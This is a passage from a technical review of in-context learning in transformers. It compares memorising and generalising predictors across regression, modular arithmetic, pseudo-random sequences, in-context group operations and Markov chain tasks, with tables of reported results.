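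Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising". A network that has learned the topics predicts new documents on them well without having stored any of its training documents. They call this specialisation and regard it as a form of generalisation within the training distribution. The objection is fair and applies equally to the coins and slopes, where the memorising predictor stores tasks rather than prompts.

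### Training dynamics and the value of learned features

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) gives an exact solution for the training of a single layer of linear attention. The weights settle fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, much as kernel regression learns the components with the largest eigenvalues first. In a 10-dimensional problem with 10 training prompts, the error on new tasks rose during training while the training error fell close to zero. With 100 prompts, both errors fell steadily.

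Neither case shows generalisation followed by memorisation. Every prompt in this model has its own task, so a network that fits 10 prompts has memorised those prompts rather than a set of recurring tasks. Linear attention also cannot express the memorising predictor. The model supports the idea that the eigenvalue spectrum controls the order of learning, but it cannot test whether the generalising predictor is a stage on the way to the memorising one.

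Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) shows how large the benefit can be. In its tasks, the output is a fixed curve applied to the input's position along a hidden direction, which differs from task to task. The paper compares two one-layer attention models. The kernel learner applies a fixed nonlinear transformation to each input before attention, while the feature learner applies a trained one after attention.

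With 24 training tasks in 32 dimensions and 1.2 million prompts, the results were:

| Model | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |

The kernel learner memorised slightly better than the feature learner but generalised much worse. It also needs longer prompts, because it takes on the order of dᵏ examples to recover the degree-k part of the curve, while the feature learner needs on the order of d to recover all parts at once. For a quadratic part in 32 dimensions, the kernel learner needs roughly a thousand examples and the feature learner a few dozen, up to constant factors. The experiment does not contradict Turnbull and Simon's result, because their kernel acts on the whole prompt and this one acts on single inputs. It does show that we can infer little about how well fixed features work from a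 proof that they are sufficient.

### Whether circuits exist or are only unnecessary

Turnbull and Simon write that one can understand memorising and generalising "without reference to feature learning or circuit formation". They argue that competition between circuits is not needed to explain why generalisation comes first and later fades, but they do not deny that transformers contain circuits. A transformer has to calculate a sum such as Σyᵢ(xᵢ·x_new) somewhere, and an attention layer is well suited to the job. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context*, had already shown that plain feedforward networks can match transformers on in-context regression and classification with the same amount of computation. Those networks still learned their features, so the result for fixed features goes further.

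The argument shows that transience can occur without circuits. It doesn't show whether circuits cause transience in transformers, because the same pattern can have different causes in different networks. One difference between the accounts is the role of weight penalties. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, the ability to copy labels from the prompt fades only if training penalises the weights that support it. Turnbull and Simon trained transformers on 256 random tasks without such a penalty, and the transformers still began to memorise. This favours the underfitting account for regression, though it doesn't refute Nguyen and Reddy's model of classification.

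Evidence from inside a transformer partly fits both accounts. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained a three-layer transformer on regression until it had lost much of its ability on new tasks. They then measured the Fisher information, which is how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in each direction of its weights. They removed all but the most influential directions from the feedforward part of the second layer. The error on new tasks fell, closing about half the gap to the network's best earlier performance, while the error on training tasks rose.

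Much of the generalising solution was therefore still present, with the memorised tasks stored on top of it in less influential directions, as expected if memorising adds corrections to a simpler solution. However, the same operation on the attention part of that layer only made both errors worse. The memorised information was concentrated in one type of component, which kernel theory does not predict and which fits the idea of separate mechanisms. In transformers trained on Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues also found that at high task diversity the loss drops abruptly to the level of the generalising predictor. This looks more like a circuit forming than like the gradual learning of a kernel's components.

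Like the theory that Carroll and colleagues used, the underfitting view implies that a network will always end up memorising if it trains for long enough, and no finite training run can refute that. The view also predicts, from how the tasks are arranged, which of two equally large sets of tasks a network will memorise first, and this is easier to test. So far, researchers have made that comparison only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and Turnbull and Simon leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to future work.

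## How far from the training tasks does the ability reach?

Most of the regression experiments drew their unseen test tasks from the same Gaussian distribution as the training tasks, so a network could succeed with a method that works only in that range. Other experiments use test tasks outside the range or change the form of the rule. A network that succeeds on these may have extrapolated, by applying a method where it had no training examples, or recombined, by building the new task from parts that appeared separately in training.

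In-context learning can fail when only the inputs change and the tasks stay the same. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed one layer of softmax attention on linear tasks. The training inputs all came from a fixed set of vectors at right angles to each other. The layer learned to attend to the examples whose input equalled the new one and to copy their output. When the inputs were replaced with vectors at right angles to all the old ones, the layer attended equally to every example and did no better than guessing. It can also fail on a new input that points along the average of the training inputs, because it has learned only how inputs differ from that average.

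### Training on part of the range

Goddard and colleagues tested transformers on tasks outside the training range by limiting the directions of the training tasks. Each task was a vector w of length 1 in ten dimensions, so tasks differed only in direction. The training directions lay within an angle φ of a fixed central direction, a region called a cap. A cap of 180° contains every direction. They trained 12 transformers on caps from 15° to 180°, drawing a new direction for every prompt, and tested each transformer at all angles from the centre.

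Transformers trained on tasks from caps narrower than about 120° did well on tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on wider caps did about equally well in every direction. Noise in the outputs moved this transition to about 135°.

For a 120° cap, the most distant test tasks were 55° beyond the edge. Using the nearest training task as the answer would give a squared error of about 0.85 on them, out of a maximum of 4 for two vectors of length 1. The transformer's error was far smaller. An ideal Bayesian predictor could not have matched this accuracy, because it assigns no probability to tasks outside the cap. Even transformers trained on 45° caps did better than this predictor on the opposite side of the sphere, though their errors there were still large.

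This is extrapolation over a modest distance. In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94% of all directions, and a 135° cap more than 99%. The component of w along the central direction ranges from 1 down to −0.5 in a 120° cap, and is near −1 for the most distant test tasks. The network therefore has to go about twice as far in the negative direction along one coordinate as it did in training, while the other nine coordinates stay within their usual range.

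But the share of directions covered does not explain the threshold. In three dimensions, a 120° cap contains only 75% of all directions, yet the transition again occurred near 120°. It also occurred at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers. Nobody has yet derived this angle from theory.

With few examples in the prompt, transformers trained on narrow caps did better than least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they had learned the approximate direction of w in training. With long prompts, the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares. Transformers trained on wide caps behaved much like least squares at every prompt length, although their error never reached exactly zero.

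Goddard and colleagues then limited the number of training tasks as well, to between 4 and 2,048, and trained 480 networks on different combinations of number and width. Three patterns emerged:

| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Failure | Failure |
| Many, in a narrow cap | Success | Failure |
| Many, in a wide cap | Success | Success |

The cap width a network needed to succeed depended on how many training tasks it had. Networks trained on few tasks from a wide cap did poorly even on new tasks inside the cap, probably because the training tasks lay too far apart. Counting tasks, as Raventós and colleagues did, therefore measures only one of two kinds of diversity and leaves out how widely the tasks are spread.

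The same transition appeared at about 135° in a classification task. It also appeared when the tasks were small neural networks, at about 60° or 135° depending on how the researchers drew the weights. Limiting the directions of the inputs instead of the tasks gave a noisier transition at about 105°.

The caps tested only the direction of w. When the researchers changed its length, transformers trained on caps of 45° or more handled shorter vectors in the same directions, although every training vector had length 1. The researchers do not report the same success for longer vectors. Testing those would be like testing on a slope of 3 after training on slopes between 0 and 1.

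### Which directions training covers

Theory is further advanced for linear attention, the simplified form without the softmax. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated how many training tasks it needs. They trained on k tasks drawn from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and compared the error on new tasks with the error on training tasks. With long prompts, plenty of training data and no noise, the difference between the two errors is

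gap = 1 − k/d when k < d, and 0 when k > d

on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, for example, the gap is 0.5. The formula has a simple geometric reading. Fifty vectors span only half of the dimensions, and the layer learns nothing about the other half, where half of a typical new task lies. With shorter prompts the change is smoother, and the gap shrinks in proportion to d/k once k is large.

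Linear attention cannot express the memorising predictor, so its threshold of 8 tasks in 8 dimensions is far below the more than 16,000 tasks that Raventós and colleagues found in full transformers. It retains a set of directions from training rather than a list of tasks.

In this theory, the new tasks still came from the training distribution. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* removed that restriction by drawing training and test tasks from two Gaussian distributions that can vary by different amounts in each direction. The error then splits into two parts, and only one of them, the mismatch between the distributions, depends on how the test tasks are spread over the directions.

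A simple version of the mismatch divides the test variance in each direction by the training variance and averages the results. Suppose the training tasks have a variance of 1.6 in one direction and 0.4 in another:

| Test variance in the two directions | Simple mismatch |
|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4, as in training | 1.00 |
| 0.4 and 1.6 | 2.13 |
| 2 and 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 and 2 | 2.50 |

Error is high when test tasks vary in directions that hardly varied in training. The third row also shows that error is lowest when test tasks lie entirely along the strongest training direction, rather than when they follow the training distribution.

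The full measure allows for the fact that a network cannot learn the training variances perfectly from limited data. With unlimited tasks and enough training prompts, its main ingredient replaces the division by the training variance with a division by

training variance + (noise variance + average task variance)/(examples per dimension)

so short prompts make the differences between directions matter less. In a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feedforward layers, the rank correlation between the full measure and the error was 0.99. The simple version reached 0.96, which suggests that most of the predictive power comes from comparing variances direction by direction.

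The theory also implies that adding training tasks can increase error when the test tasks lie mainly in the weaker training directions. When there are few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks use can work better, because the network then learns the important directions well rather than all of them badly. Letey and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as training tasks are added.

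A Gaussian distribution with some variance in every direction gives every task a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking none of these tests is out of range. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the extreme case where the variance in some directions is practically zero. Suppose there are three inputs, and half the training prompts use rules like y = ax₁ while the other half use rules like y = bx₂. The rule y = x₁ + x₂ never occurs in training, but it is the sum of two rules that do. The rule y = x₃ is not a combination of training rules.

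Kwon and colleagues proved that linear attention solves the first of these new rules and fails on the second. Over a long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ comes close to the task vector w itself. Training teaches the layer to keep the components of w in directions that the training tasks used and to discard the rest. The vector (1, 1, 0) therefore passes through unchanged, while (0, 0, 1) becomes zero. If the training tasks span q dimensions and the test tasks are tilted out of that space by an angle θ, the error beyond the noise is

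q sin²θ

which is the variance of the discarded part. At 30° the layer misses a quarter of the task's variance, and at 90° it misses everything.

A six-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained on two groups of tasks that each spanned five of 20 dimensions, behaved the same way. With long enough prompts, its error on mixtures of the two groups fell nearly to zero, and its error on tilted tasks settled at the value the formula gives. The ideal Bayesian predictor for its training data would treat each task as belonging to one group or the other, so the transformer again generalised by departing from that optimum.

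Kwon and colleagues conclude that networks appear to succeed outside the training distribution because the test tasks lie in the space that the training tasks span, so the networks are recombining what they learned rather than extrapolating. This is consistent with an experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager, cited by Goddard and colleagues, in which transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to all the training vectors.

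The spanning condition does not explain Goddard and colleagues' results. Even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions, which span the whole space, so the condition is met at every width they tested. In Kwon and colleagues' simplified layer, reversing the sign of every output in the prompt reverses the prediction, so a layer that can handle w can handle −w equally well. But the transformers trained on narrow caps failed on those opposite tasks.

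A likely reason for the difference is that the tasks in Kwon and colleagues' theory average to zero, whereas those in a narrow cap do not. In ten dimensions, the average task in a 45° cap is a vector of length 0.76 along the central direction. A transformer could do well in such a cap by assuming this average and making small corrections, but it would then do badly on tasks from the opposite side of the sphere. In line with this, Goddard and colleagues found that, early in training on a 45° cap, the network used only the part of each input that lay along the central direction. But nobody has tested whether the nonzero average causes the failure. Training tasks that span the space therefore seem to be necessary but not sufficient for wide generalisation in these networks.

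### New families of functions

Transformers do worse when the form of the rule changes. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on mixtures of function families. The transformers were close to optimal at recognising which family a prompt came from and at learning the particular function within it, but they failed in various ways on functions from outside those families. In a workshop paper, *Can Transformer Models Generalize Via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?*, the same researchers argued that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any broad ability to generalise.

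One of their negative results concerned combinations of functions that the network had learned separately. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on one such combination would change that result. They trained two transformers on five kinds of function each. Both trained on φ sin x, φ cos x, φ sin 2x and φ cos 2x, where φ is a random weight. The fifth kind was φ sin 3x for one transformer and weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x for the other.

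The table gives their average squared errors on sums that neither had trained on, after 31 to 40 examples:

| New function | Trained on single waves only | Also trained on one kind of sum | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| sin 2x and cos 2x | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | 0.097 |
| cos x and cos 2x | 0.0078 | 0.0009 | 0.091 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
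| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| All four | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

Training on one kind of sum reduced the error on the sum of all four waves more than 200-fold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers generalise within a type of problem, such as sums of waves, but not from one type to another, such as from single waves to sums. They say a network must be trained on a way of combining functions before it can combine other functions in that way.

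The division is less sharp than this conclusion suggests. The transformer trained without sums did well on sin x + cos x, and fairly well on sin 2x + cos 2x. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency add up to a single shifted wave, so these sums are close to functions it was trained on. Generalisation within a type was also uneven for products of waves. Training on one kind of product lowered the average error on products, measured after 11 to 20 examples, only from 0.025 to 0.011, and did not help with cos x times cos 2x.

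Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a large language model, on the same kinds of function. Despite its extensive earlier training on other material, it too generalised within types of problem but struggled to generalise between them.

The failure on sums conflicts with another of Kwon and colleagues' experiments. They trained a transformer on multiples of three cosine waves, never on their sums, and it had a low error on all mixtures of the three. In both studies the new functions were weighted sums of functions from training, so both met the condition about spanning the space. The experiments used different waves and inputs, and Kwon and colleagues' prompts had 150 examples, while Zhang and colleagues' had about 40. Longer prompts may help, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment the average error on sums was falling only slowly by the end, from 0.056 after 21 to 30 examples to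 0.049 after 31 to 40. Until someone varies these conditions one at a time, it will be unclear when a transformer can add up functions it was trained on only separately.

### Tasks composed of familiar steps

A network may be able to solve a new task through intermediate steps even when it cannot produce the answer directly. Tong and colleagues tested this on addition with Llama3.2-3B, a small language model that could already add numbers of up to five digits. They trained it on six-digit addition, and the new task was to add seven-digit numbers.

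One plan used only operations that the model had practised: six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by 10 and a final step that combines the results. For example, to add 3,456,789 and 1,234,567, such a plan could add the first six digits of each number to get 469,134, multiply by 10 to get 4,691,340, add the last digits to get 16, and combine the two results to get 4,691,356. The other plan's steps included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably.

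The probability that the model gave to the correct result stayed fairly steady from step to step with the first plan but fluctuated more with the second, which also led to worse performance than answering directly. Breaking a task into steps therefore helps only if the model can carry out the steps. The errors of the steps add up in Tong and colleagues' bound, so ten steps with an error of 1% each could produce a total error of up to 10%, and a single step with an error of 30% could add more than all ten combined.

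The researchers designed this task as a recombination of known operations. They supplied the plan and trained the model on each operation, including the one that combines the partial results. The experiment does not show that the model could find such a plan from examples of seven-digit sums. Finding one would be much closer to learning a new task in context.

### Drawing a shape absent from training

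The most striking case of apparent novelty comes from a different kind of task, generating new data that resemble the prompt. In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers*, Adibi, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on sets of points in a plane. The points came from the outline of a face and from its eyes, but never from a mouth. When a prompt contained points along a smiling mouth, the transformer produced new points along the same curve.

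Neither the outline nor the eyes would have given points in the right place, so the network was clearly not choosing between them. To show how a transformer might produce the right points, Adibi and colleagues constructed one that runs a known sampling procedure. The procedure starts from a random point and moves it in small steps, each time using a weighted average of the points in the prompt. Points near the current position get the most weight, and softmax attention can calculate exactly these weights. The procedure works for any set of points, so it needs no stored knowledge of mouths or faces.

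The construction shows what a transformer can express, and Adibi and colleagues do not claim that training finds it. The simplest version of the construction may just reproduce the points in the prompt. The evidence that the trained network did more is a plot of its generated points, which does not measure how closely those points follow the curve or how far they are from the examples.

The mouth is not obviously composed of the outline and the eyes, although Adibi and colleagues call the experiment a "held-out compositional test". The experiment is better compared to the induction head, whose rule works for any tokens, because placing new points near the given ones is a similar rule. The network applied a familiar procedure to unfamiliar content, and the prompt showed the shape it had to draw. Estimating an out-of-range slope requires more, because the network must infer a hidden quantity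 from the examples and then apply it to new inputs.

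## Unseen tasks in modular arithmetic

On the coin and slope tasks, a network can come close to the right answer on an unseen task by using a similar training task. This doesn't work in modular arithmetic, because tasks with nearly equal parameters give unrelated answers. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on a family of modular arithmetic tasks, tested them on held-out tasks, and then examined the networks' internals.

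### A prompt worked by hand

Arithmetic modulo 29 keeps only the remainder after division by 29, so 20 + 15 = 6 and 2 × 15 = 1. Each task is a rule of the form

z = ax + by mod 29

where every number lies between 0 and 28. The pair (a, b) is the task parameter, and there are 29 × 29 = 841 possible pairs. A prompt contains up to 32 triples (x, y, z) that follow one rule. The network predicts each z from its x and y and the earlier triples, and never receives a or b.

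Suppose a prompt contains (1, 2, 13) and (4, 1, 17) and ends with (6, 5, ?). One solution is to find the rule. The examples give a + 2b = 13 and 4a + b = 17, so a = 3 and b = 5. The missing number is then 3 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 43, which is 14 modulo 29. Another solution is to combine the examples without finding a and b. Twice the first input pair plus the second is (6, 5), so the missing number is 2 × 13 + 17 = 43, which is again 14 modulo 29.

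A similar training task doesn't help with an unseen one, because any two different rules agree on just 1 input in 29, the same rate as guessing. For example, (3, 5) and (3, 6) agree only when y = 0. The examples also have no noise, so three from an unseen task usually rule out every training task and leave the memorising predictor with no prediction. A network that solves unseen tasks accurately must therefore be doing something other than choosing one training task.

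The unseen tasks that He and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" are held-out pairs from the same set of 841 as the training tasks. With 256 training tasks, each value of a occurs in about nine of them, so a held-out pair usually combines values of a and b that each appeared in training in other pairs. The test therefore does not show how the network would handle a value of a that never occurred in training.

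The networks also needed training data arranged in a particular way. The researchers chose tasks in groups of four that formed the corners of a rectangle in the grid of pairs, so each task shared a coefficient with two others. Each batch contained every training task equally often, with the same inputs for each task. The networks did not learn without these balanced batches.

### Four phases

The researchers held out both some of the tasks and some of the inputs (x, y). This produced four kinds of outcome, which they separated using a threshold of 75% accuracy. In all four, the model succeeded on training tasks with training inputs.

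| Phase | Training tasks, new inputs | Unseen tasks, training inputs | Unseen tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| In-distribution generalisation | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Success | Success | Success |

In the third phase, a network can infer a new rule but can apply it only to inputs that appeared in training. Inferring the task and calculating the answer are therefore partly separate abilities, and most regression experiments do not distinguish between them.

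Networks trained on a larger share of the inputs did better on new inputs. Their success on unseen tasks depended mainly on the number of training tasks. Six-layer networks succeeded when trained on at least about 256 tasks, or 30% of all possible tasks. As accuracy on unseen tasks rose, accuracy on the training tasks fell, which suggests that the networks had changed their method rather than added to it. Networks needed more training tasks when the prime was larger than 29.

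At 256 tasks, the six-layer network learned to solve unseen tasks but lost the ability with further training. Four-layer networks sometimes showed the same pattern, but it disappeared with more tasks or more inputs. He and colleagues attribute the loss to competition between memorising and generalising circuits, though they infer this from the shape of the learning curves. Their map of the phases uses early stopping and the best of three runs, so it shows the best performance a network can reach, which may be better than its performance at the end of training.

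The smallest network that solved unseen tasks had two layers. It needed more than 256 training tasks and skipped the second phase, going straight from memorising to solving unseen tasks. Its accuracy on training tasks fell especially sharply during this switch, as one would expect if it had little capacity for both solutions.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, repeated the experiment with six-layer networks and between 32 and 512 training tasks. Accuracy on unseen tasks was again high with 256 or more training tasks, provided the inputs had been used in training. When the inputs were also new, the networks succeeded only at the highest task counts, and their success depended on the share of inputs used in training. The study kept the special arrangement of tasks and batches, so it does not show whether the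 threshold depends on that arrangement.

They also looked for a sign of generalisation that requires no correct answers. They sampled several plausible versions of the network's weights and measured how much the versions disagreed:

disagreement = entropy of the average forecast − average entropy of the forecasts

Disagreement dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, as accuracy rose. Within a prompt, disagreement is a less reliable guide to accuracy, because it first rose and then fell as examples accumulated, while accuracy rose throughout.

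### From ratio matching to modular regression

He et al. propose that the networks combine examples, as in the second solution above. With only one example, a network can only rescale it, a method called ratio matching. Given (1, 2, 13), for instance, it can answer (15, 1), because 15 × (1, 2) = (15, 30) and 30 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 29. The answer is 21, the remainder when 15 × 13 = 195 is divided by 29. The network cannot answer (6, 5), because that is not a multiple of (1, 2) modulo 29.

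The networks' successes fit this account closely. After one example, they were right on the multiples of its input and wrong elsewhere. After several, the four-layer network also solved many inputs that were not multiples of any single example's input, so it must have combined examples, a method called modular regression. The two-layer network was worse at combining examples.

The 840 inputs other than (0, 0) form 30 families of 28, and the members of each family are all multiples of one another. Thirty-one random examples cover about two-thirds of the families, so ratio matching alone could reach roughly 65% accuracy by the end of a prompt. A high score on unseen tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a complete method than it appears, and the pattern of errors is more informative.

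In long prompts, one wrong label did not affect the four-layer network, which still performed well when about 40% of the labels were wrong. A network that relied on only two examples would fail whenever either was wrong, so the four-layer network probably uses many examples at once. The two-layer network was much less robust to wrong labels.

### Circles inside the network

In the two-layer network, one first-layer attention head attends to the current token and the two before it. Each example has three tokens, so this head appears to group an example's numbers together. A second-layer head attends to the current and earlier examples, and spreads its attention over more examples as the prompt grows. It appears to compare inputs in order to rescale them.

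The geometry of the first head's output reflects logarithms modulo 29. The powers of 27 modulo 29 are 27, 4, 21, 16, 26 and so on, through all 28 non-zero numbers. A number's position in this list is its logarithm, and multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For example, 4 is second and 21 is third, and their product, 84, leaves a remainder of 26, which is fifth. If the numbers are arranged around a circle in this order, multiplying by 4 rotates each number two places, and multiplying by any other number rotates them by that number's logarithm.

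He et al. found such circles when they plotted the head's output along the two directions in which it varied most. The logarithm of x set the position on a large circle, and the logarithm of y set the position on a small circle at that point, with zero in the centre. The pattern stayed the same across tasks. In the second head, the circles changed with the task and the preceding examples, which means its output contains information about the current rule.

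These findings are observational. The researchers did not ablate or patch either head, and left the question of which heads matter to future work. The plotted directions accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the first head's output and 20% in the second's. The circles were less regular in networks trained on fewer tasks, which links the circles to success on unseen tasks but does not show that they cause it. The researchers also found no clear sign of how the network adds rescaled examples together, the step that separates modular regression from ratio matching. The wrong-label test intervened on the prompt rather than on the network's internal signals.

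### Predicting pseudo-random numbers

Later work on a related problem supplied some of the missing interventions. A linear congruential generator is a simple program that produces random-looking numbers with the rule

next = (a × current + c) mod m

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to continue such sequences. In the easier version, the modulus m stayed fixed and the test used new values of a and c. In the harder version, m was new as well.

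With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8, a sequence that starts at 1 continues 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. In binary, it is

001, 000, 011, 010, 101, 100, 111, 110

In every generator with a power of two as its modulus and the longest possible period, the last binary digit repeats every two steps and the last two digits repeat every four. A network can therefore copy the last two digits from four steps back without knowing a or c. The researchers tested only generators with the longest period.

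A network with one layer and one attention head solved the fixed-modulus version for m = 2,048. Its head attended most strongly to the number 2ᵏ steps back, for the largest k that fitted in the prompt, and accuracy jumped each time a larger k became available. When the researchers blocked all but the strongest attention link at each position, the network could still copy the low digits but could no longer get the high ones right. Part of its success on new parameters comes from a copying rule that works for all parameters, much like an induction head. The rest requires information from the weaker links.

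Transformers needed at least three layers to generalise to new moduli. The test moduli were absent from training but within the range of the training moduli. Tao and colleagues found that different first-layer heads grouped numbers by their remainders when divided by different prime factors of the modulus. For the modulus 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², they replaced the output of the head for the factor 7 with an average value. The network could then no longer predict the base-7 digits, and its accuracy on the other digits fell but stayed above chance.

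Another head attended to the largest numbers so far, which give a rough estimate of the modulus. When the researchers patched this head's output from a sequence with modulus 1,024 into a run with modulus 2,048, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. Patching other heads never had this effect. This is causal evidence that the network estimates a hidden parameter from the prompt and uses the estimate. How it then calculates the high digits remains unclear.

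The choice of training sequences mattered too. Networks trained only on sequences short enough to repeat within the prompt did not generalise to new moduli, because copying was enough to solve those sequences, but networks trained only on longer sequences did generalise. Even training on many tasks may therefore never teach a general method if they all allow a shortcut.

Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied permuted congruential generators, the family that includes the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. These generators scramble and shorten each number before output, which hides the simple pattern. For each fixed modulus m up to 2²², transformers still predicted sequences with new values of both a and c. They needed to see about ½√m numbers from a sequence to reach 90% accuracy, or roughly 1,000 for the largest modulus.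 For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training succeeded within the researchers' budget only when it built on training with smaller moduli.

For the modulus 2¹⁶, about a million pairs (a, c), or 0.2% of the valid ones, were enough. As the number of training pairs grew, accuracy early in the training sequences fell while accuracy later in new sequences rose. This resembles the trade-off between memorising and generalising in He and colleagues' experiment. The accuracy on new sequences also answers the objection that the network might only recombine familiar coefficients, at least for these generators, because neither a nor c had occurred in training.

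### When symbols change meaning in every prompt

The circles and remainders are possible because the token for 4 always means 4. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed these fixed meanings in *In-Context Algebra*. Their tasks are finite groups, sets with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as the rotations of a square. Each prompt assigns letters to the elements at random and lists up to 200 facts such as "ab = c". The network then has to complete a new fact.

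A four-layer transformer trained on groups of up to ten elements was almost perfect on new facts, even when neither the fact nor its reversed form appeared in the prompt. It did equally well on eight-element groups that were not in its training data, which included two of the five groups of that size.

Todd and colleagues identified several rules that the network uses. The simplest is copying an answer from the prompt, including the answer to "ba" when the question is "ab". When they patched one head's output from a prompt that contained the answer into one that did not, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The head also copies false answers if the prompt contains them.

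A second rule uses the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged. One head favours both letters in the question, and then the copying head suppresses whichever letter the earlier facts show to be the identity. Shifting the network's internal signals along one direction made it favour both letters even when neither was the identity, which confirms the first step.

A third rule works by elimination. Suppose a group has three elements, p, q and r, and the prompt gives qp = q and qq = r. Combining q with different elements must give different results, so qr can only be p. The researchers found one set of internal directions for the candidate letters and another for the eliminated ones, and patching either set changed the answer as expected. This evidence is somewhat weaker than that for the copying head, because the researchers had trained the directions to produce that effect.

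None of these rules requires the network to identify the group or estimate a task parameter. Apart from reversed copying, which fails in some groups, they hold for all groups, so they carry over to unseen ones. The network's accuracy was much lower, at about 60%, on questions that required chaining several facts through the associative law, (ab)c = a(bc). On new facts, averaged over prompt lengths, a program with all the proposed rules could solve 84.7% of cases and the network solved 87.3%, so the rules do not explain all of the network's successes.

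The network also did fairly well on semigroups, which are associative but need not have an identity. It did worse on quasigroups, which allow elimination but need not be associative, and failed on magmas, which need not have any of these properties. The failure on magmas reveals little about the network, since no method can infer a missing product when the products follow no rule.

Todd and colleagues did not find the circular representations that appear when numbers have fixed tokens. A letter that stands for a different element in every prompt has no fixed position on a circle. The circles in He and colleagues' networks are one way to solve unseen tasks when tokens keep their meaning, but a network without them may still do more than memorise.

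## Do memorising and generalising models use different circuits?

The rules that Todd and colleagues traced work for any group, and an induction head works for any tokens, so neither explains what happens inside a network that memorises its training tasks. Gibson and colleagues traced both memorising and generalising circuits in a single transformer design, mainly by varying the number of training tasks and the length of training.

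They used Park and colleagues' task, in which a network predicts the next state of a ten-state Markov chain. They drew K chains at random, with every table of transition probabilities equally likely, and trained the network on sequences of up to 256 states from those chains. The task diversity, K, ranged from 8 to 1,024 in the main runs. The network has two layers, each with one attention head and one feedforward layer, and its residual stream holds 64 numbers at each position.

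### Counting states and counting pairs

A network can gather two kinds of statistics from a sequence. Single-state statistics record how often each state occurs, and pair statistics record how often one state follows another. An example with three states shows the difference:

A B C A B A

A occurs three times, B twice and C once. The pairs are AB, BC, CA, AB and BA, so B has followed A both times that a letter came after A.

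Suppose training used only two chains. The first usually moves round the cycle A → B → C → A, and the second usually moves the other way. Each takes its usual step with probability 0.8, stays where it is with probability 0.1 and moves in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. Both spend a third of their time in each state, so distinguishing them requires pair statistics rather than single-state statistics. Four of the five steps in the sequence follow the first chain's usual direction and one follows the second's, so the odds in favour of the first chain are 8⁴/8 = 512 to 1.

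After the final A, four ideal predictors give these forecasts for the next state:

| Predictor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalising | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Pair generalising | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Single-state memorising | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Pair memorising | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

These are the four algorithms that Park and colleagues called unigram and bigram inference and retrieval. The generalising predictors use the coin formula, extended to several outcomes. For B after A, the pair version gives

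(times B followed A + 1)/(times any state followed A + number of states) = (2 + 1)/(2 + 3) = 0.6

The two memorising predictors differ only in the evidence they use to identify the chain.

The next state depends only on the current one, so patterns longer than a pair add no information. This makes the pair generalising predictor the best rule for new chains and the pair memorising predictor the best for training chains. With 128 training chains, the pair memorising predictor needs about 100 states to approach its lowest loss, while the single-state version needs about 1,000. The pair generalising predictor needs about 10,000 states to do comparably well on the training chains. As K grows, the single-state memorising predictor gets worse because short sequences no longer identify the chain, and it eventually falls behind the pair generalising predictor.

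### Four phases of training

Gibson and colleagues compared each network's forecasts with those of the four predictors throughout training, giving equal weight to training chains and new chains from the same distribution. The network almost always resembled one of the four. Early in training, whatever the value of K, it forecast from the frequencies of single states in the prompt. What it learned next depended on K:

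| Training chains | Phases after single-state generalising |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Single-state memorising, then gradually pair memorising |
| Between about 94 and 7,000 | A sudden change to pair generalising, later pair memorising |
| More than about 7,000 | A sudden change to pair generalising, which should then last |

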